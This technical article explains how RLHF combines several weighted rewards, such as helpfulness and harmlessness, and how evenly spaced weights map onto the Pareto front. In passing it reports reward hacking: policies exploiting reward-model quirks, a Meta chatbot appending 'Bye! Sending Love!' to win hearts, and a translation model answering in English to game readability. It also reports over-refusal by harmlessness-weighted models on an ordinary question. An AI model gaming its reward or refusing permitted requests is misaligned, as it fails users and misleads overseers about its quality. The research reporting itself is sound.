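# Weighting several rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and covering the trade-off frontier evenly

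## Several rewards, one model, and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to write responses that people prefer. A second model, the reward model, scores each response. One score is often not enough. A company may want its assistant to be both helpful and harmless, for example, and train a separate reward model for each quality. Developers usually train on several rewards at once by combining them in a weighted sum. The weights affect how strong the model is on each quality, so a developer who wants a range of trade-offs trains several models with different weights. However, evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced trade-offs, and researchers have tried several ways to correct this.

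### From comparisons to a trained model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule of behaviour a policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained. Before RLHF begins, the model has usually learned to predict text and to imitate written examples of good answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect human feedback to add most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, almost anyone can say which of two answers is better, even without being able to write down a formula for a good answer.

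RLHF therefore starts from comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

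The reward model is then trained on these comparisons. It is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference d between their scores, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward has no natural zero. A large gap between two scores means that people reliably chose one response over the other, not that the choice mattered much to them.

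In the last step, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

The last step goes wrong if pushed too far, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one model's scores and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the extra reward came from that model's quirks rather than from better responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a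 cruder case at Meta, where a model trained too hard to earn heart-emoji reactions from users began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

The standard precaution is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. Training then subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy makes a piece of text more probable than the reference model would. The less likely the reference model was to write the text, the larger the penalty. A coefficient, β, scales the penalty, and a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Zhou and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety in the responses. Bai and colleagues found diminishing returns from moving away from the reference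 model. For much of training, reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The penalty reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, since Meta's model produced its affectionate sign-offs even though the team used one.

Not every developer follows this recipe exactly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls RLHF "fiddly" and describes two successors. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's critiques of its own outputs, based on written principles.

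### Why developers use several rewards

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of how changing the weights changes a response. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow any stated mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear, and recommended hunting as a good way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and obtain a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it wrote, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

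The refusal is harmless but unhelpful, so a reward model for harmlessness can reasonably rank it first, and one for helpfulness will rank it last. The middle response is almost as helpful as the most helpful one and a little more cautious. Many people would pick it, but neither reward alone ranks it first.

Bai and colleagues found this opposition in their own data. They collected the two kinds of comparison separately. Some crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better response, while others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned a preference that often ran against the second quality. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, also reports that among its ten best models, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on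 harmlessness. It attributes this partly to style, since helpfulness favours detailed answers and harmlessness favours refusals.

A reward model trained on one objective can be extremely lopsided. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested their harmlessness-only reward models on both prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer. These reward models scored the right response higher in 98.7% of the cases that called for refusal, but only 5.8% of those that called for an answer.

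Bai and colleagues found that a single reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed data, and that larger models did this better and depended less on the exact mixture. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, Meta's developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model might struggle to do well on both. Tanwar and Atanasova's results support this concern. They trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The models trained on both reproduced 57% of the specialised models' correct judgements on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. However, all 54 came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues would expect mixed data to cause the most trouble for small models.

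A better reason to keep the rewards separate, which holds at any size, is that the developer can change the trade-off by changing a weight, without retraining the reward models. In a reward model trained on mixed data, the proportions of the mixture fix the trade-off.

### Dominance and the weighted sum

With two rewards, a model's score is a pair of numbers, its average helpfulness and its average harmlessness over many prompts. One pair dominates another if it is at least as high on both rewards and higher on at least one. If each pair is higher on a different reward, neither dominates, and the choice between the two models depends on what one values. The Pareto front is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. At any point on the front, raising one reward means lowering the other.

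Suppose a developer has trained the six models below, with invented scores. The last four columns will matter in a moment.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at w = 0.1 | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | **8.2** |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.8 | **6.4** | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| D | 1 | 8 | **7.3** | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
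| E | 8 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **6.5** | 7.7 |
| F | 4 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Model A is not on the Pareto front, because E is both more helpful and more harmless. F is not on it either, because C is equally harmless and more helpful. The front consists of B, E, C and D, in order from most helpful to most harmless. On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, these four models form the upper-right edge of the set of points.

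A weighted sum of the two rewards can choose among the four models that dominance cannot rank. Helpfulness gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and harmlessness gets 1 − w. At w = 0.5, model E scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, more than any other model. Turning several objectives into one number is called scalarisation, and this version, with non-negative weights that add up to one, is linear scalarisation. As w rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the table, the best model changes from D to C to E to B, so changing the weight moves the choice along the front. A and F never win because, as long as both weights are above zero, a dominated model always has a lower sum than the model that dominates it. In training, the weighted sum replaces the single reward, and the policy optimisation goes on as before.

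Helpfulness and harmlessness have to be traded against each other only at the front. Below it, a developer can still improve both together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares several trained models by how often their responses beat those of the model they started from. A model trained on helpfulness alone won 72.5% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 60.7% on harmlessness, although it wasn't trained for harmlessness. Safe RLHF, a method that adds a learned cost for harm, reached 79.4% and 76.5%, and the paper's own method reached 80.7% and 82.1%. Each model does better than the one before on both measures, so the first two lay below the front.

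### Knowing the trade-off, or choosing it afterwards

How much of the front a developer needs depends on when someone chooses the trade-off. If the desired trade-off is known before training and a weight expresses it, the developer can train one model at that weight and doesn't need the rest of the front.

Often nobody knows the right weights in advance. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give the example of a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. If pollution has a market price that changes daily, the right weight becomes known only after the planning, so it makes sense to prepare a set of plans and pick one when the price is known. In other cases the weight never becomes known. A new railway line may spoil a beautiful view, and the planners may be a committee whose members disagree about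 what the view is worth. Roijers and colleagues also note that setting a weight in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) later distinguished six such situations where the survey had three, but kept the main division between known preferences, which allow a single policy, and preferences that are unknown or hard to state, which call for a set of policies to choose from.

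Language models can easily fall into the second situation, because it is hard to predict how a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness will affect a chatbot's manners without talking to it. Users also have different values, so Zhou and colleagues aim to produce a whole front of models from which each group can choose the one that suits it.

Han and colleagues at Meta compared three weightings for a chatbot with three reward models: one for helpfulness, one for safety, and one that predicted whether a user would react with a heart. They held the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, trained variants with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reaction, and tested all three on real users. Compared with the variant with a weight of 0, hearts rose by 9.7% at 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Both of these variants lost a similar amount of safety, but the 0.3 variant lost more helpfulness. Comparing the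 variants allowed the team to judge 0.1 to be the healthy balance.

A set of options serves this purpose only if it represents the whole range. If five of six models behave almost alike, the person choosing has in effect two options, and may never learn that an attractive compromise lay between them. Training more models can fill the gaps, but it takes a lot of computing. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, one run for each of eleven weights took about 102 hours in total on a high-end graphics processor, for a model that is small by present standards. When only a few runs are practical, it matters where on the front each resulting model falls.

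Evenly spaced weights can produce unevenly spaced models on the trade-off front. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) tested even spacing with a half-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and another its faithfulness to the post. From a common starting point, they trained six models at weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for the same number of passes over the data. When the models were plotted by their two average scores, the longest of the five gaps between neighbours was about 5.9 times as long as the shortest. Each measurement used only 64 prompts, so this figure is rough, but its standard deviation over ten such batches was only 1.15.

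## How a weighted sum of rewards is trained into a language model

Jiang and colleagues obtained their six summarisers by changing one number in the training objective, the weight w. For a prompt x and a response y, let r₁(x, y) and r₂(x, y) be the scores from two reward models. Let π be the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy that maximises

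w · E[r₁(x, y)] + (1 − w) · E[r₂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E means the average over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. Because averaging is linear, weighting the two average rewards gives the same result as weighting the two scores of each response and then averaging. Training programs use the second method. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) allows any penalty for departing from the reference model in this formula, but the KL divergence is the usual choice.

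Jiang and colleagues subtract the full penalty from each reward before taking the weighted sum. Because the weights add up to one, the sum still includes the penalty exactly once, and the best policy at each weight is the same. The axes of the front do change, because each coordinate is now a reward minus a penalty.

### One PPO update

PPO approaches the maximum in small steps. Every update follows the same sequence, shown here with invented numbers and w = 0.7:

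1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. Both reward models score each response. Suppose one response gets 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness.
3. The program weights the scores and adds them: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.
4. It subtracts the penalty, which for a single response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model. If the policy makes the response 7.4 times as probable, the logarithm is 2. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 0.9. Averaged over many responses from the policy, this logarithm equals the KL divergence.
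5. It subtracts an estimate of what the policy usually earns on this prompt. A separate network, the value model, supplies the estimate, say 0.5. The difference, 0.4, is the advantage.
6. It adjusts the policy to make responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable. PPO gives no credit for moving a probability further than a set fraction, commonly 20%, from its value when the batch was written. This keeps one batch from changing the policy much.

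Real programs apply the penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) and the weighted score at the last one. Only steps 2 and 3 differ from training on a single reward.

In step 3, the program applies the weights to the rewards. *STAGE* (2026), which deals with training on 15 criteria, does this in one of its baselines. A large language model gives each response 15 scores, and the program adds them with weights of 1/15 before it estimates any advantage. The program can instead compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages with weights. If it does nothing else to the numbers, both orders give the same update, because an advantage is a difference between rewards, and a weighted sum of differences equals the difference of the weighted sums. The order matters when the program also rescales the rewards or the advantages, as many newer algorithms do.

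### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, leave x out of the notation, and write R(y) = w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y) for the weighted reward. The objective for this prompt is the sum, over all possible responses y, of

π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution, π*, by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y)) / β) / Z

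where exp is the exponential function and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of R(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Under this best policy, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward.

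Suppose, for example, that a model has only three possible responses to the earlier question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With invented scores and β = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

| Response | r₁ (helpful) | r₂ (harmless) | Reference model | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 2 | 0 | 60% | 8% | 40% | 78% |
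| List with legal advice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30% | 57% | 54% | 21% |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 10% | 35% | 7% | 1% |

Changing w shifts probability smoothly from one response to another. At w = 0.5 the list with legal advice has the highest weighted reward, but the plain list still has a probability of 40%, because the reference model gave it a higher probability and β is fairly large. The probability of the list with legal advice would rise to 98% with β = 0.1, but would stay close to its starting value, at 32%, with β = 5.

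Only the ratio of the rewards to β appears in the formula, so doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving β. The formula also shows that training cannot reach a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, since Z is a sum over every possible text. PPO only approximates π*, and two runs with the same weight can produce different models.

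### The same objective without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for π* to give the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus β log Z. Z is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels and their rewards differ by βD, where D is the difference between their values of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). DPO puts βD into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The language model thus replaces the reward model, and training requires no sampling or value model.

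Zhou and colleagues extended this to several rewards in 2023 with multi-objective direct preference optimisation, or MODPO. The difficulty is that βD now stands for a difference in the weighted sum, while people compared the responses on one quality at a time. Suppose the comparisons concern helpfulness, which has weight w, and write Δr₁ and Δr₂ for the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness. For the optimal policy, βD = w Δr₁ + (1 − w) Δr₂, and so

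Δr₁ = (βD − (1 − w) Δr₂) / w

MODPO substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer first trains a model of harmlessness, which supplies Δr₂, and then uses the corrected formula to train a policy on the helpfulness comparisons for each weight. The correction adds two lines of code to DPO.

Before the policy has moved from the reference model, D = 0. With w = 0.5, if the more helpful response is two points less harmless, the formula gives (0 + 1) / 0.5 = 2, or a predicted 88% chance that people find it more helpful. People did find it more helpful, so the prediction is already good and training barely raises the response's probability. If the response is instead two points more harmless, the prediction is only 12%, and training raises its probability much more. At w = 1 the correction disappears and MODPO becomes ordinary DPO. At w = 0 the formula would divide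 by zero, but Zhou and colleagues can use a policy trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone.

A simpler method is to run DPO on both sets of comparisons and weight the two losses (the prediction errors that training minimises). This aims at a different policy from MODPO because, for a pair of responses that appears in both sets, it averages the two probabilities of being preferred, while MODPO averages the two rewards. Averaging probabilities reduces the influence of strong preferences. For example, if one response scores four points higher on helpfulness and one point lower on harmlessness, the average reward difference at equal weights is 1.5. The two probabilities are 98% and 27%, which average to about 63%, equivalent to a reward difference of only 0.5.

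In theory, MODPO and multi-objective RLHF with PPO have the same optimum. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with seven-billion-parameter models, MODPO's trade-off front between helpfulness and harmlessness was at least as good as PPO's and took less than a third of the compute. PPO did slightly better at the harmless end, perhaps because a model can easily discover refusal by trial and error. MODPO also did consistently better than weighting the losses. However, only reward models and GPT models rated the responses.

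Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, later tested MODPO on seven pairs of objectives, each pairing helpfulness with another objective. On data rated by people, the more helpful response was the less correct one in only 3% of comparisons, and both helpfulness and correctness improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of comparisons, and under the main training setting no weight improved both. On data rated by GPT-4, the other objective (honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following) got worse at every weight, although it conflicted with helpfulness in fewer than 20% of comparisons. Much of this apparent trade-off came from long, repetitive responses, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 without retraining. A front plotted from reward scores can therefore show a trade-off that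 partly reflects how the model generates text. They trained only one model per weight, so chance also affected their results by an unknown amount.

Most of MODPO's successors try to remove the separate reward model. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) argues that training one gives up part of DPO's efficiency. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) learns from comparisons alone and replaces the weighted sum with constraints, maximising one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), places this method in a wider theory of learning under constraints.

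Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, return to weighting the losses. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model reduces that loss fastest, and these gradients can conflict. Their method adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise improve least, and caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety with three families of models. They also criticise MODPO for needing separate reward models for different weights, but Zhou and colleagues use a single harmlessness model for every weight and retrain only the language model.

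### What a weight means when rewards have different scales

A reward's influence on the weighted sum depends on its scale as well as its weight. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10 across a model's responses. With equal weights, the second supplies about 99% of the variance of the sum, so the response with the higher sum is almost always the one with the higher second reward. Even with 0.9 of the weight on the first reward, the second supplies 55% of the variance. Most of the change in behaviour then happens when the first reward's weight is close to 1, which is one reason evenly spaced weights can produce models crowded together on the trade-off frontier.

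Rewards differ in scale partly because a learned reward model's scores spread out more when the human choices it was trained on were more consistent, and partly because developers set other scales by hand. In a tool-calling task, where a model must call external software correctly, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 0 or 1 for format and one between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the call.

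The usual remedy is to standardise each reward. The developer measures its mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of responses, then subtracts the mean from every score and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z absorbs any constant. Dividing by the standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, has the same effect as using weights of w/σ₁ and (1 − w)/σ₂ on the original rewards. If the standard deviations are 1 and 10, equal weights on the standardised rewards are equivalent to weights of 0.5 and 0.05 on the original ones. These weights add up to 0.55 instead of one, which shrinks the rewards relative to the penalty. Scaling them to add up to one, at about 0.91 and 0.09, gives the same policy only if β is also made about 1.8 times as large.

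A weight on an original reward sets how much one point counts in the sum, while a weight on a standardised reward sets how much one standard deviation counts. Weighting by points makes sense when the points have a clear meaning, such as one for each test a program passes. Standardising is easier to defend for learned reward models, whose units depend arbitrarily on the comparisons used to train them. But it doesn't make two rewards equally important. If nearly all responses are already safe, the safety reward varies little, and standardising magnifies small differences that may not matter.

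### Normalising each reward or only the sum

Many recent projects replace PPO's value model with a comparison between responses, which takes less compute. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, developers have usually added them and then normalised the sum. This does not solve the problem of scale, because it divides every reward's contribution by the same number.

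*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the correlations are 0.10 and 0.995, so training almost ignores the first reward. MO-GRPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

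They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to score well on readability by answering in simple English, with no Japanese. GPT-4o-mini chose the GRPO model's translations over the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately. In translation to Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with separate normalisation.

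Two further experiments make the case for normalising within each group less clear. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for outputs in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO nearly matched their method, with a preference rate of 71.5% against 74.0%. Standardising the rewards once, with means and standard deviations measured before training, worked almost as well as normalising in every group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than the per-group calculation, although fixed statistics can fail when the kind of text changes. They tested only equal weights.

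Liu and colleagues at Nvidia arrived at almost the same method from a different problem. Suppose a group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both points, the advantages are the same, so the policy learns no more from satisfying both objectives than from satisfying one. Normalising each reward separately and adding the results gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), uses a weighted sum of these separate advantages and then normalises the total across the whole batch.

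In the tool-calling task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy after GDPO and 30.2% after GRPO, over five runs per method. In mathematics, models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, another small model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore roughly preserved the model's accuracy, and it also cut the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%.

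Normalising each reward separately did not make the weights reliable controls. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On the AIME problems, the share of overlong responses moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. It clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. They attribute this to the length reward being easy to earn, since a model quickly learns to write short responses almost regardless of the weight. When they granted the length reward only to correct responses, lowering its weight steadily relaxed the length limit. A developer who wants a range of trade-offs may therefore have to redesign a reward before changing its weight has much effect.

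Separate normalisation also changes the weights from prompt to prompt. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation within the group. A reward that varies little among the responses to one prompt therefore gets more weight on that prompt, but a reward that doesn't vary at all drops out.

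Correlated rewards cause another problem because the sum counts what they share once for each reward. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs with three rewards, this overlap made up 49% of the variance of the normalised sum. They tried to remove it by transforming the advantages into uncorrelated components before weighting them. The training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. The transformation can also make a reward's effective weight negative, so that training lowers that reward. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the reward with the smaller weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics task where two rewards were nearly identical, the policy learned to lower one of them from 0.67 to 0.13.

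*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of the original rewards, including the developer's relative weights, and changes only the number that divides it. In the paper's worked example with three rewards, one supplies 91% of the variance and so almost alone determines the size of the update. *CorrGRPO* replaces the standard deviation of the sum with a quantity that depends on the correlations between the rewards but not on their scales.

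Hu and colleagues compared the three approaches on programming problems, measuring the average success rate over four benchmarks for models of four sizes. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at seven billion parameters. At every size, CorrGRPO beat the better of the two by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. The advantage of normalising each reward separately thus depends on the task, and no method has yet done best everywhere. The choice of normalisation also matters when comparing fronts, because the same w can stand for different trade-offs under different normalisations.

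### One run for every weight

Each weight needs a separate fine-tuning run to produce its policy, whichever algorithm the developer uses. Zhou and colleagues trained six models to cover the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, changing the weight in steps of 0.2. Changing β or the scale of a reward means repeating every run.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights vary in steps of 0.2, two rewards have 6 combinations, three have 21 and four have 56. Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third in their experiments with three rewards, which gives 10 combinations.

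Storing a model for each reward weight is a smaller problem than training one. Tsoi and Dönmez used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. The developer can then store one copy of the large model and one adapter per weight, but each adapter still needs its own training run. Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to cover five intermediate weights with six trained models, using either the nearest model or a blend of the two neighbouring ones. Neither method consistently matched a model trained directly at the desired weight.

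## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Training at more weights fills the gaps between models only if some weight produces the missing trade-offs. Papers on language models often warn that a weighted sum cannot reach parts of the Pareto front, but reinforcement learning theory implies that it can reach all of it, at least for average rewards. The two claims differ mainly in which policies are allowed and what is measured.

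### Supported and unsupported points

On a plot with the first reward on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The line slopes downwards and gets steeper as w rises. A higher sum moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope, so maximising the weighted sum means moving the line as far in that direction as possible while it still touches the achievable set.

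A supported point is one that the line touches last at some weight, which means it has the highest weighted sum at that weight. All four models on the front in the earlier table were supported, but a front can also contain unsupported points. Suppose three models earn rewards of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. Their weighted sums are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the middle model never has the highest sum, and a developer would get only the two end models however many weights they tried. The middle model is unsupported because it lies below the straight line that joins its neighbours.

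*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weighted sum can miss points in this way when policies are deterministic. A deterministic language model would always give the same response to the same prompt.

### Policies that randomise

Language models normally sample their responses. Suppose the three pairs are the rewards of three possible responses to one prompt. A policy that gives the first response half the time and the third the other half earns (0.5, 0.5) on average. This beats (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards, so the second response is no longer on the front.

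The same argument works for any two policies. If a developer tosses a coin to decide which of them answers, the average rewards lie on the straight line between the two policies' own averages. Changing the coin's bias reaches every point on that line, so the set of achievable average rewards is convex. At each point on the front of a convex set, some straight line touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives a weight at which the point is optimal.

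Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable trade-offs is convex for multi-step tasks, provided the policy can choose its action probabilities freely in every situation. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular, and so had considered weighted sums too weak.

Weighted sums still often do badly because, without a penalty, the front has flat sides and corners. In the example, the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Any weight above 0.5 on the first reward selects (1, 0), and any weight below 0.5 selects (0, 1). At exactly 0.5, every point on the line is equally good, so training could return any of them. In larger problems, nobody knows in advance which weights make a whole flat side optimal, and a tiny error in one of them makes training return a corner instead.

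They fix this by adding a term to the reward that favours random behaviour. The KL penalty has the same effect in RLHF, because a mixture of two different policies has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses equally often and β = 0.1. A policy that always gives the same response has a penalty of 0.11. Subtracting this from both rewards puts the two ends at (0.89, −0.11) and (−0.11, 0.89), and the point halfway between them is (0.39, 0.39). But the policy that gives each end response half the time has a penalty of only 0.04, which puts it at (0.46, 0.46). The front now bulges outwards, and each line touches it at a single point.

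As w rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then 0.6, the optimal policy's average rewards, before subtracting the penalty, now move smoothly from (0.48, 0.48) to (0.68, 0.29) and then (0.83, 0.15). A smaller β makes the change more abrupt. At β = 0.01, the first response's probability rises from 2% to 98% between w = 0.48 and w = 0.52. A larger β makes the change more gradual but pulls the policy away from maximizing the rewards. Lu, Herman and Yu saw both effects in a simulated hopping robot, where a stronger term made training faster and more stable, but final performance dropped at the strongest setting.

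### Occupancy measures and hidden convexity

The coin-toss argument has a gap, because a language model chooses each token separately rather than tossing one coin and then following a fixed plan. Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B. AA earns (1, 0), BB earns (0, 1), and the other two responses earn nothing. One policy always writes A and another always writes B. Averaging their probabilities at every token makes all four responses equally likely, which earns only (0.25, 0.25) on average.

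An occupancy measure solves this problem. It records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. For a language model, a situation is the prompt plus the text so far. In the example, the steps are as follows:

1. Record each policy's behaviour. The first policy writes A at the start in 100% of responses, and A after A in 100%. The second does the same with B.
2. Average the two records. The new record has A at the start in 50% of responses and B in 50%, then A after A in 50% and B after B in 50%.
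3. Turn the record back into a policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its situation. At the start, A and B each get a probability of 50%. After A the policy always writes A, and after B it always writes B.
4. Calculate the rewards. The policy writes AA half the time and BB half the time, and so earns (0.5, 0.5).

These steps work in general because the average of two valid records is a valid record, and a policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward. Averaging two records therefore averages their expected rewards. In tasks with no fixed end, the record gives later steps less weight. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that a policy that changes its rule over time cannot reach any additional pairs of rewards.

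Jiang and colleagues, who measured the uneven spacing of the six summarisers, use the same change of variables for training with a KL penalty. The training problem is generally not convex in the policy's probabilities, but it is strongly convex in the occupancy measure, a property known as hidden convexity. Strong convexity guarantees a single optimum. If the policy visits every situation at least occasionally, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that each weight has exactly one optimal policy and that every point of the front can be reached with some weight.

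### Do fixed weights miss part of a language model's front?

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts, and that this is especially serious for language models. The proof is the sliding-line argument, which is correct for any front with a dent. The claim about language models also requires that their fronts have dents. The paper's reason is that the mapping from a model's parameters to its rewards is highly non-linear and non-convex. This doesn't show that the fronts have dents, because a non-convex mapping can still produce a convex achievable set, as the mapping from token probabilities to rewards does in the two-token example.

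The frontier can have a dent if the model cannot represent every policy. Suppose that the two-token model ignores its first token when it writes the second, and writes A with the same probability p both times. Its rewards are then (p², (1 − p)²). At p = 0.5 they are (0.25, 0.25), and no other value of p does better on both. However, every weighted sum is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no choice of weights gives a value of p between 0 and 1.

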